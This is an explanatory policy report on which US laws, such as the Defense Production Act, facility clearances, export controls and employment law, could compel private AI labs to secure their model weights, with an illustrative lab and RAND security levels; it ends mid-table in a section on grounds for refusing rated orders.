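# Legal authorities a US government could use to impose security on private AI labs

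## What the government would be ordering, and what gives an order legal force

Several federal laws let the US government control privately held technology to protect national security. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose an invention, and the Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear weapons information as secret no matter who produced it. Other rules cover companies that hold classified information and companies that export sensitive goods or software.

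Forecasters and officials now ask whether the same powers could make an AI company guard its models as closely as the military guards its secrets. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier labs, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others. They are private businesses and own what they make. To impose security on them, an official would have to decide exactly what to demand, then find a law that makes it binding.

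### Why one file matters so much

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, over weeks or months of computation until the model produces good answers. Anyone who has the weights, the model's code, and its architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together) can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a research organization that advises the government, explains why this file deserves particular attention. A competitor who builds a similar model from scratch needs data, research and a lot of computing power. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is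 a word or part of one). Many employees know the architecture, an engineer can memorize it, and the thief might be able to infer it from the weights anyway.

Once a copy of a model runs on a thief's machines, the owner cannot monitor it, limit what it does, or get it back. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

A lab has secrets besides its model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and know-how that make models better. These are held in source code, documents and people's heads, and a person could pass some of them on in a brief conversation, which guarding the weights file would not prevent. But the file is easier to guard, because it is large and because most people who use a model never need to read the weights themselves.

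### The five security levels

RAND's 2024 report also supplied the security scale that most people in the field now use. The scale defines each level by the attacker a system can probably stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker the system can likely stop | Some of the measures RAND listed |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, a cloud provider's ordinary physical security |
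| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encryption, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central weight storage, interfaces that hinder copying, approval by several people for sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors |
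| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved, and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security agencies. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about the lowest security levels but disagreed deeply about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights, with some insisting on a number in the low tens.

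*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) has since described in detail what the top level would require. The draft, a preliminary version 0.1, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes decision-makers from AI labs, data center operators, chip providers and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It puts the lab's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and run only code that the lab has tested and signed. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave. The rooms follow the construction rules for government facilities that hold compartmented intelligence, and nobody works in them alone.

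The draft has no legal force, and the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the facility. It also depends on things that only the government can supply. A private employer can screen staff only from sources lawfully available to it, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether that is enough against a state adversary. They name classified contracts, information sharing and new statutory authority as possible remedies. The National Security Agency's highest grade of network encryption equipment is also available only to the government and its contractors.

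Time is also a constraint, and a statute can't remove it. Some of the protections have to be designed into AI chips before manufacture, which takes years. The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Labs could not comply with an order to meet the full standard by next month.

The public cannot reach anything on the isolated network, so a lab could not use it to serve a model to customers over the internet. As the draft stands, an order to hold a model at this standard would also require the lab to stop selling access to that model.

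### Five demands

An order to "secure the lab" is too vague for a company to obey or a court to enforce. It breaks down into five demands, and a law that authorizes one may not authorize another.

The mildest order would require a lab to tell the government how it protects its weights and to let inspectors check. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 called for part of this. It told the Commerce Department to require developers of certain powerful models to report who held the weights and what measures protected them, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

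Hardening means meeting a set technical and physical standard for storing and using the weights. For example, an order could require a lab to remove every copy from laptops and ordinary servers and keep the weights only in enclaves. Some labs would have to change their practices, since *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes weights as sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware. The government would also need a standard to base the order on. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that defense, intelligence and AI-testing bodies establish consensus guidelines for protecting weights and prototype them in a government facility, which suggests that no agreed government standard exists yet.

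Vetting means screening staff and revoking some people's access to the weights. The government might require a federal background investigation for everyone with access, and give the lab sixty days to cut off anyone who fails. A lab that tried something similar on its own could violate federal immigration law, which generally forbids employers to hire or fire based on citizenship status unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A cautious lab might therefore prefer a formal order to an informal request.

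Withholding means not publishing, releasing or transferring a model or a research result. The Commerce Department demanded this in a June 2026 letter that told Anthropic not to provide two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person (in export law, broadly anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee). *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group aligned with the Trump administration, notes that the ban extended to Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the letter combined withholding with a crude form of vetting.

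Supervision means accepting government security personnel inside the company with power over its practices. For example, a National Security Agency officer might work at the lab and have a veto over every transfer of weights between buildings. Without the veto, the officer would be advising the lab rather than supervising it.

### Whom a statute, a regulation, an executive order and a contract bind

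A statute binds anyone its text covers, so Congress can impose a duty on a company that has never sold the government anything and enforce it with fines or prison. An agency can bind the same companies by regulation, but only within the power Congress has delegated to it by statute. The agency usually publishes a draft for comment first, and a court can strike down a regulation that exceeds the delegated power.

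The government can write security terms into a contract that go far beyond anything it could impose by regulation, and a company that wants the work will often accept them. But a contract binds only the parties that sign it, so a company can avoid the terms by declining the work.

An executive order is primarily an instruction from the president to the people who work for him, though newspapers often report it as a law. One example, on advanced AI, is Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Nearly every "shall" in its working sections applies to an official or a committee, such as the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Homeland Security, or the director of the personnel office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise describes the order as directing agencies to harden federal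 infrastructure and work with the private sector.

The order's section on the labs directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. A lab could ignore the whole order without breaking the law. A presidential memorandum from the same month, which the America First Policy Institute quotes, is also limited to voluntary cooperation. It directs agencies to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect AI technology from theft.

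Biden's reporting requirement had stronger legal backing. The Institute for Law & AI traces the requirement's force mainly to section 705 of the DPA, which authorizes the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." An earlier executive order had delegated that authority to the Commerce Department. The authority therefore came from Congress, and Biden's order was only one step in applying it to the labs. But a president could undo that step without a vote in Congress, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

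Some executive orders bind private people directly. Sanctions orders are a familiar example, and they have legal force because a statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, gives the president power to block transactions. The president also has some constitutional authority, but in 1952 the Supreme Court refused to let President Truman use it to seize the country's steel mills.

The same test applies to less formal documents. Their legal force depends far less on their title than on whether the demand rests on a power that covers the company and the conduct in question. The letter to Anthropic in June 2026 was neither a statute nor a regulation, but it invoked Commerce's export control powers, which rest on a statute.

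### What two forecasts assume

Two widely read forecasts rely mostly on contracts. In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), a leading lab's contract with the Defense Department gains extra security requirements, then mandatory clearances for everyone who works on its models, and finally a joint management committee with government members. Military and intelligence personnel also join the lab's security team, though the scenario names no law for that step. Before the story splits into two endings, the DPA appears only in a contingency plan for taking rival companies' data centers, not as a way to secure weights. According to a summary of *AI 2027*, the lab signs because its leaders want to stay on good terms with the president. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is less specific about the legal form. He expected something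 like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture set up through defense contracting, which the labs would join more or less voluntarily. Both are plausible accounts of how a cooperative lab might come under government security, but they are much less useful for a lab that refuses.

### Theft is a different problem from use and release

The government's two best-known confrontations with a lab in 2026 were about the use of Anthropic's models and access to them, not the risk that somebody might steal the weights. One concerned the terms on which the military could use the models. The other, which produced the Commerce letter, concerned who could have access to models that Anthropic had already released, after users found ways around the models' safeguards.

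These are separate issues, though all of them involve AI and national security. A lab could cut off every foreign customer and still keep its weights on a badly protected server, or have the best security in the industry and still disagree with the Pentagon about what its model may do. The 2026 disputes are good evidence of how quickly officials will act and how a lab responds to pressure, but weak evidence that the same powers could force a lab to rebuild its data centers.

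According to a reportedly leaked text, the June letter covered two models by name but not their successors. The America First Policy Institute points out that labs use new models internally for weeks or months before anyone outside hears of them, and as of early 2026 it estimated that these models were about two months ahead of the public ones. The undisclosed models are better targets for a foreign intelligence service, and a restriction on a released product does nothing to protect them.

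The two problems overlap when a lab publishes its weights for anyone to download. There is then no secret to protect, which is why RAND left such models out of its analysis. A government that wants to keep a model from adversaries therefore has to consider stopping the lab from releasing the weights, as well as making it secure them.

### An illustrative lab

An invented lab, with illustrative figures, helps show what each legal authority would reach. The lab has 900 staff with access to its model weights: 540 US citizens, 120 permanent residents and 240 foreign persons. Its best model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at two bytes each in a two-terabyte file. The lab keeps copies in four data centers, two in buildings it owns and two in buildings it rents.

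The number of staff who would lose access depends on the rule the government chose. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) notes that responding to an AI crisis will often require clearances that only US citizens can obtain. Requiring everyone with access to hold such a clearance would exclude 360 people, or 40 percent, before any clearance investigations began. A rule that barred foreign persons, as export law defines them, would exclude 240. If the government followed the strictest of RAND's experts and limited access to the weights to a few dozen people, most of the citizens would lose access too.

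Real labs may depend on foreign staff more than this one does. The America First Policy Institute says that over half the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, including permanent residents. It also suggests that unvetted Chinese nationals may make up as much as half of all researchers. The second figure would leave very little room for Indians, Canadians and Europeans, so it deserves little weight without better evidence.

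The size of the file shows why experts argue about limits on outgoing data. At one gigabyte per second, two terabytes would leave the building in about 33 minutes. To stretch the theft to a full year, the lab would have to cap outgoing traffic at roughly 63 kilobytes per second:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 31,500,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

At about four bytes per token, that cap allows some 16,000 tokens a second, enough for around 320 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each. A research group could probably work within that limit. A public service with 100,000 simultaneous conversations would need about 20 megabytes per second, and at that rate an attacker could send out the whole file in 28 hours. Some of RAND's experts called such limits incredibly useful, while others called them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because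 they had different kinds of lab in mind.

Under the SL5 draft, each enclave must sit within a single facility, with no network connection to other enclaves, and any transfer above the data cap must travel on encrypted physical media. The illustrative lab has four sites, so it would need four enclaves and couriers to carry each new version of the model between them. Two of those enclaves would be in leased buildings. An order addressed to the lab does not by itself bind its landlords, so either the government would need a power that covers the landlords directly, or the lab would have to get the same terms into its leases.

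## Attaching security to government contracts: facility clearances

A company must accept the government's security rules before it can do classified work. Those rules already cover much of what an official might want to require of a frontier lab, including background investigations, approved buildings and limits on foreign ownership. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* both describe scenarios in which labs come under government security in roughly this way, through defense contracts.

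The rules belong to the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), which President George H. W. Bush created in January 1993. According to the National Archives' *Executive Order 12829* (1993), the program is meant to safeguard classified information that the government releases to its contractors, licensees and grantees. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), available in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, sets out the detailed requirements.

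The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the program for the military and 35 other agencies. According to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, there are more than 12,500 cleared facilities, and DCSA's share of all classified federal contracts is 90 to 95 percent.

### How a company gets a clearance

A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company is eligible to hold classified information. Despite the name, it applies to the company and the people who control it, not to a building.

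A company cannot apply for a facility clearance itself. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the company must need classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement. Wanting a lab to be better protected would therefore not be enough, and an official would also have to find the lab some classified work.

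The contract then needs a security specification, usually on a form called the DD-254, that identifies which information in the contract is classified and how the company must handle it. The specification matters to a lab because the duty to protect applies to the information it lists.

The company also has to name a senior manager responsible for the whole operation, a security officer to direct its protective measures, and an official to run its insider threat program. One person can hold more than one of these posts, but each holder needs a personal clearance at the same level as the company's. DCSA also reviews anyone else with power over the company's management, such as directors and large shareholders. It either requires them to obtain clearances or lets the board formally exclude them from classified information. At a lab, the senior manager would probably be the chief executive,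 so a chief executive who could not get a clearance might hold up the company's.

Even then the company may not store anything secret on its premises. DCSA has to approve its rooms and computer systems separately.

### Foreign owners

Frontier labs raise very large sums, and some of it may come from abroad. Under the manual, a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest could use its power over the company to reach classified information or disrupt a classified contract. Such a company is ineligible for a facility clearance until it adopts a remedy that satisfies DCSA. The remedy depends mostly on how much power the foreign owner has.

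| Foreign owner's position | Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares but has no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board certifies every year that the owner has no access to classified information |
| Has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
| Controls the company | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board; access to Top Secret and other especially sensitive information usually requires a separate national interest finding |
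| Controls the company | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens whom the government has approved vote the owner's shares, and the company's access has no special limits |

Every remedy except the board resolution also requires a permanent security committee of cleared directors, and the company's security officer works under that committee's authority. DCSA can also require separate computer networks and offices. If the foreign influence comes from something other than share ownership, the eCFR lists remedies such as ending a loan or contract and reducing income from foreign sources.

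A lab with a passive foreign investor might need only a board resolution. Negotiations could be much harder for a lab that relied on a foreign government for data centers or much of its revenue, and the lab might have to change its business before starting classified work.

### Inspections and loss of the clearance

DCSA generally reviews a facility every 12 months if it stores classified material or operates under a foreign-ownership remedy, and every 18 months otherwise. Its inspectors may arrive unannounced and examine any area or container the company controls. The company must cooperate to keep its clearance.

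DCSA is stretched. GAO counted 4,634 reviews in fiscal 2025 and 479 industrial security staff, about one for every 26 facilities. DCSA documented 815 security violations that year, most of them spills, such as classified information turning up on an unclassified system. GAO says the Pentagon has since moved more people into industrial security and plans further changes by the end of September 2027.

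Inspectors may also know little about the technology they inspect. The *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025), which the nonprofit research organization MITRE wrote for the Pentagon, describes a space company that DCSA told to build two identical launch pads for the same rocket, one for commercial payloads and one for the government's. The company refused. A similar dispute could arise over a lab's computing cluster. However, MITRE drew mainly on interviews with industry, and contractors have an interest in lighter rules.

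If a company falls short of its security requirements, DCSA can temporarily invalidate its clearance. This bars the company from new classified contracts, although existing work can continue if the agency that ordered it agrees. If the company cannot or will not fix the problem, DCSA can revoke the clearance. DCSA seldom does so. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide for employers on a jobs site, cites budget documents that record 24 invalidations and no revocations in fiscal 2025.

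A company can also ask DCSA to end its clearance. It must then return the government's classified material or dispose of it as DCSA directs, but it keeps its own models, data centers and commercial customers.

### How long it takes

DCSA does not publish a processing time for facility clearances. Jones reports that it issued 1,132 in fiscal 2025 and that it returns 67 percent of the packages it receives because they are incomplete. Common problems are in the ownership charts and the answers about foreign interests. Companies have 20 days to file their governance documents and 45 days to submit the managers' investigation requests, but those deadlines apply to the applicant and don't indicate when DCSA will decide.

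Better figures exist for some of the steps. MITRE found that reviewing foreign ownership and agreeing on a remedy commonly takes 40 weeks or more. An initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes 243 days on average and a Secret clearance 197 days, according to DCSA figures from September 2026 reported by the news site ClearanceJobs. Industry representatives told the program's advisory committee that accrediting a facility takes 12 to 18 months, according to its minutes (NISPPAC 2026). Approving a classified computer system takes 64 days on average.

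If all the steps that can overlap did, a lab starting from nothing might need 12 to 18 months, with the building taking the longest. If accreditation had to wait for a 40-week ownership review, the total would be about 21 to 27 months. DCSA can shorten the wait by granting interim clearances, and a lab that already holds a clearance could skip many of the steps. Still, an official who expects a theft attempt this year should not count on a new facility clearance to stop it.

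### The program protects the government's secrets

The larger difficulty is that the program may not cover a lab's weights. The manual allows the government to classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A lab usually makes its weights for itself, with its own money, and they do not become classified just because the lab holds a clearance or keeps them in the same building as classified documents.

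A lab could hold a Top Secret clearance, earn the highest rating at every inspection and still keep its best commercial model on a poorly protected server. The inspectors would have no mandate under the program to make the lab move the model. Executive Order 12829 requires any direct inspection to follow the terms of a contract, license, grant or regulation, and reviews under the manual are meant to check how the company protects classified information.

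A lab can also keep its government work separate from everything else, perhaps in a subsidiary with its own building and staff. DCSA processes parents and subsidiaries separately and decides whether the parent needs a clearance too. Separating the work would be an obvious choice for a lab that wants government revenue without changing how its researchers work, but it would leave the most valuable weights outside the cleared part of the company.

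The National Archives text also allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to share classified information with organizations under a designated critical infrastructure program, and to inspect the recipients. The government could use this authority to warn labs about foreign hacking operations without buying anything from them. The warnings might improve the labs' defenses considerably, but the mandatory protections would cover only the warnings, not the model weights.

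### Labs that already do classified work

Several frontier labs have chosen to do national security work. In June 2025 Anthropic announced models for national security customers and said access was limited to people working in classified environments. A month later the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, with help from OpenAI engineers who hold security clearances. By then, Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon had broken down over the terms for military use of its models.

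These announcements are evidence of classified work, but they don't show what clearance each company holds or which parts of the company it covers. Companies have little reason to be more specific, since the manual bars them from using a facility clearance in advertising or promotion.

They also do not show that any lab keeps its main weights under NISP rules. When a lab installs a copy of a model on a classified network, the network's security protects that copy and the government data it processes, but not the copies the lab keeps elsewhere.

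### Writing the weights into a contract

An agency could try to close this gap by having a lab make a classified model. Suppose the illustrative lab agrees to train a version of its best model on secret intelligence reports. The resulting weights would incorporate classified information, and the lab would have produced them for the government, so the agency could classify them and name them in the contract's security specification. The lab would then have to keep those weights on approved systems in approved rooms and let only cleared people work on them.

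The new file would be well protected, but most of its abilities would come from the commercial model the lab started with. A foreign intelligence service could steal the commercial version from one of the four data centers and get nearly everything except the intelligence reports.

The government could avoid this by funding a new model from the start and keeping every copy classified. It would then be paying for an entire frontier training run, and the lab could not sell the model to the public. This is closer to a national project than to a security condition on a private business.

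An easier approach is to write security requirements for the commercial weights directly into the contract. An agency that buys access to a model could require the lab to keep all copies of the weights at RAND's fourth security level, admit government inspectors, and report any attempted theft within a day. The weights would not need to be classified, because the contract would bind the lab. The Institute for Law & AI counts conditions on federal funding among the most promising existing powers for overseeing frontier models, but its analysis covers tracking and licensing AI development, not theft.

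The agency could withhold payment or end the contract if the lab broke these terms, and a lab that falsely certified compliance would risk a fraud suit under the False Claims Act. But the duties would normally end with the contract, and the lab would compare the cost of meeting them with what the government was offering. The 2025 agreements had a ceiling of $200 million each, about what RAND cited as the cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra. That is probably too little to persuade a lab to rebuild its data centers and slow its research.

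Besides the revenue, a lab that refuses classified work gives up most access to classified intelligence about who is trying to steal from it. It also has no ordinary way to get its staff cleared, and it cannot obtain the National Security Agency's best encryption equipment. A lab seriously worried about state hackers might value these benefits more than the money. A lab that refused would still be free to train models and sell them to everyone else, unless the government also excluded it from other federal business as a penalty.

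### Controlled unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information is sensitive but not classified, and a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect it. Defense contracts commonly require companies to protect this information on their own networks with a standard set of controls and to report breaches.

The definition leaves out most model weights. Under the text in the eCFR, it excludes information that a company holds in its own systems unless the information came from an agency or somebody created or held it for one. A commercial model that a lab trained for its own customers does not qualify, but a model that the lab built for an agency might, if a law or policy also called for its protection.

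The standard controls have to be practical for thousands of ordinary suppliers, and they also fall far short of what RAND thought necessary to protect against the most capable states. An agency that wanted stronger measures for a lab's weights would do better to specify them in the contract than to rely on this label.

### Which of the 900 staff could get clearances

Clearances seem to be the program's most useful tool for vetting, because federal investigators can see records that a private employer cannot. In the illustrative lab, ordinarily only the 540 US citizens could get clearances. The director of the Pentagon's hearings office told the advisory committee that 98 percent of clearance decisions are favorable, according to NISPPAC. At that rate, about 11 of the 540 would fail. The real number could be higher, because people who expect to fail often avoid jobs that require a clearance,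 and the lab did not hire its researchers with clearances in mind.

But the lab could not request clearances for all 540 citizens. The manual requires contractors to limit requests to the minimum number of employees they need, and forbids them to build up a "cache" of cleared employees. Each person must need classified information to perform a classified contract. If the lab's contract required 60 people, it could request roughly 60 clearances. The other 480 citizens would still handle the commercial weights with whatever screening the lab did itself.

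An agency could instead require a different kind of background investigation for people who work under its contract. Jones notes that agencies arrange such checks for access to government computers or bases, and that needing one does not qualify a company for a facility clearance. A contract could require these checks for everyone with access to the model weights, if the agency had the authority and the investigators.

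The other 360 people are 120 permanent residents and 240 foreign persons. Under the manual, they can receive only a limited access authorization, which DCSA can grant in rare cases. The person must have unusual skills that are urgently needed for a specific contract and that no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available to provide. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve the authorization, and the information must be releasable to the person's own country.

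Some leading AI researchers could probably meet the test of unusual skill, but the authorization does not cover Top Secret information, intelligence information or communications security material. If an agency classified a model as Top Secret, all 360 would lose access, though a handful might keep it if the model were classified as Secret. The manual also bars non-citizens from temporary access while they wait.

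### The law on citizenship discrimination

A lab that reserved sensitive jobs for citizens before it had a government contract could violate the immigration law on citizenship discrimination, section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code. The law applies to employers with more than three employees and protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. Permanent residents can lose this protection if they do not apply for citizenship soon after becoming eligible.

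If the illustrative lab fired its 120 permanent residents for not being citizens, it would probably violate section 1324b. Its 240 foreign persons have much less protection under that section, because its ban on citizenship-status discrimination does not cover people on temporary work visas. Other laws still protect them. For example, a lab that rejected engineers for their Chinese ancestry would violate the federal ban on national-origin discrimination.

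The section covers hiring and firing but does not mention day-to-day assignments. A lab therefore has more legal freedom to move a permanent resident to a project without access to the weights than to dismiss her. Reassignment would be enough for many security purposes, although a researcher who can no longer work on the best model may well resign.

The section allows discrimination that a law or government contract requires, or that the Attorney General finds essential for the employer to do business with a government agency. A contract clause that lets only US citizens access the weights would thus give the lab a defense that it would not have if it acted alone. The clause has to require the restriction itself, so a promise to maintain "strong security" would not be enough. A classified contract that employs 60 people also would not justify a citizens-only policy for all 900 of the lab's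 employees.

Employers can misjudge in good faith whether the law requires them to restrict hiring by citizenship or immigration status. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had turned away refugees and people with asylum because it misread export law as requiring this. The department dropped the case in 2025 before a court decided the matter, but a lab's lawyers would still want the government's requirement in writing.

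### What this route reaches

The program's ordinary rules bear on all five demands, but mostly only where classified information is involved. Covering the commercial weights would require additional terms, and the lab would have to agree to them.

| Demand | Under the program's ordinary rules | With additional contract terms |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Inspections and incident reports about classified information | The same for every copy of the weights |
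| Hardening | Approved rooms and systems for a classified model | A set security level for commercial models |
| Vetting | Clearances for people who need classified information | Background checks for everyone with access to the weights |
| Withholding | A ban on disclosing classified information | Government consent before the lab releases or transfers a model |
| Supervision | Cleared outside directors, trustees or proxy holders at some foreign-owned companies | A government officer at the lab with agreed powers |

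Facility clearances are weakest at providing government supervision. The outside directors and proxy holders are private citizens, and the security officer is a company employee. The manual does not provide the powers that a National Security Agency officer would need to veto transfers of model weights, and a lab would have good reason to resist granting them in negotiations. The lab could also refuse the contract, unless the government had the power under the Defense Production Act to make it accept one.

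## Using the Defense Production Act

A lab can refuse an ordinary government contract, but the Defense Production Act lets the president make a company accept certain orders and perform them ahead of its other business. The government routinely uses this power to buy things. No court has decided whether the government can also use it to change how a lab stores its own model weights in order to protect them.

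Congress passed the Act in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War. It originally had seven titles, including one that let the president requisition private property, but that title and three others expired in 1953. Of the rest, Title I covers compulsory orders and resource allocation, and Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains the definitions, a power to gather information, and a procedure for agreements between competitors.

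### What counts as national defense

Title I orders must promote the national defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), "national defense" covers programs for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and directly related activities. In 2003 Congress added "critical infrastructure protection and restoration" to the definition.

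The Act's language on protecting critical infrastructure is an awkward basis for guarding model weights, though it sounds like a good one. The Act defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their degradation or destruction would have a debilitating impact on national security. Copying a model's weights doesn't degrade or destroy them, and the lab's customers may never notice the theft. A government lawyer could reply that the theft destroys the country's lead over its adversaries, which is much of what makes the model vital.

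The lawyer would not need that argument for a lab that supplies the military, because protecting a model the Pentagon relies on is directly related to a military program. A lab with no defense business would have better grounds to object, though the statute leaves a lot to the president's judgment.

### Reports and inspections

Section 705 of the Act, the main legal basis for President Biden's reporting requirement, lets officials require reports and records, question people under oath, and inspect a company's books, premises and property. They must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. The information must also help them administer or enforce the Act, which includes studying whether American industry can support the national defense.

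The Commerce Department has long used the Defense Production Act to survey industries. In 2011 it required telecommunications companies to list the foreign-made equipment in their networks and report certain security incidents. A survey of how AI labs protect their weights would be similar.

Commerce could ask the illustrative lab where it keeps each copy of its weights, who can read them, whether anyone has tried to steal them, and what outside testers found. It could then send inspectors to check the answers, within constitutional limits on searches. Because section 705 applies to "any person," Commerce could also question the landlords of the lab's two rented data centers.

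Ball and Frazier (2026) read Title VII narrowly in *Kicking the Tires*. They call it a "potpourri" of provisions that mostly help officials administer the rest of the Act. They accept that officials may inspect a company's records and property to find weak points in supply chains, but they do not think officials can easily use the Act to compel a lab to disclose a model to the government.

Ball and Frazier were responding to a proposal, under discussion in May 2026, for the government to review new models before release. A demand for security information is much closer to the traditional use of section 705, because it concerns a supplier's weak points and the lab can answer it without handing over the model.

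### The reporting duty of 2023

Executive Order 14110 required AI developers to report, on an ongoing basis, their training plans, how they protected their model weights, their defenses against attacks on the training process, and the results of safety tests. Until Commerce set a permanent threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters.

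By January 2024, companies were about to start reporting their safety tests, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). That September, Commerce proposed a regulation to put the reporting on a regular schedule. Each quarter, a company would have had to tell Commerce whether it had trained a covered model or planned to within six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. Commerce estimated that the rule would cover at most 15 companies.

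The proposal tied its security questions to the Act's purpose. Commerce reasoned that the government could not rely on a model for national defense without knowing whether the model could withstand hostile interference, so it needed to know about the developer's cybersecurity. This is probably the best answer to the objection that section 705 has nothing to do with AI security.

Commerce had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no court ruled on the reporting duty. A final regulation would have been harder to remove, because an agency usually has to repeat public notice and comment to repeal one.

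The reporting duty also set no minimum security standard. A lab that kept its best model weights on an unlocked laptop could have complied by reporting that it did so. Section 705 would let the government discover such a weakness, but officials would need another legal authority to make the lab fix it.

### Agreements among competing labs

A lab may hesitate to pay for strict security if rivals without it can save money and do their research faster. The labs could promise to adopt the same measures, but their lawyers would worry about antitrust law. Competitors can often lawfully agree on a security standard, but an agreement to delay releases or jointly build secure data centers carries more antitrust risk.

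Section 708 of the Act gives companies a defense against federal and state antitrust claims when they follow an approved voluntary agreement. The president, or an official acting for him, must first find conditions that may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. Officials can then work out an agreement with the companies. The Attorney General, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the same purpose.

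The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used this procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers share information and coordinate. It held a public meeting on the agreement in May 2020 and put it into effect in August. Labs might move as quickly if they already agreed on what they wanted.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, September 2026) describes senators' attempt to give AI companies separate antitrust protection. Section 708 may offer narrower protection than the senators wanted, but it is already law. It would suit agreements on a common hardening standard, a shared system for reporting attacks, or joint purchases of secure hardware. Any lab could still decline to join, including the one most worth stealing from, which might have the most to lose by slowing down.

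### Priority and compelled acceptance

Section 101(a), in Title I of the Act (50 U.S.C. § 4511(a)), lets the president require companies to give defense contracts priority over all others. To assure that priority, he can also require any person he finds capable of performing such a contract to accept it. These powers do not cover employment contracts.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls the priority power the Act's workhorse. The Pentagon has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year, and most suppliers treat them as ordinary business. If an AI lab has too little computing power to serve everyone, a rated order could put the government's requests ahead of other customers'.

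Commerce's regulations require a rated order to include a priority rating, a delivery date, an authorized signature, and a statement that the order is for national defense use and that the supplier must follow the regulations. The usual rating is DO. A DX rating, for the most urgent programs, outranks it. The company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order.

A company that accepts a rated order must also use the rating when it buys what it needs to fill the order. For example, a lab that had to build a secure enclave could place rated orders for servers and network equipment, and the suppliers would have to give those orders priority over unrated ones. This could save months when hardware is scarce. The rating might also help with the two rented data centers, since the lab could place rated orders with the landlords for building services they already provide.

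### When a company can refuse

The regulations, at 15 CFR 700.13, give a company several grounds for rejecting a rated order, provided that it does not discriminate among customers.

| Ground for refusal | How a lab might use it against a security order |
|---|---|
| The buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment | The lab's standard terms leave it free to decide where and how it runs its models |
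| The company does not supply the item or perform the service | The lab does not sell hosting at the required level of security |
| The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | The lab has never sold copies of its weights, or has not yet released the model |
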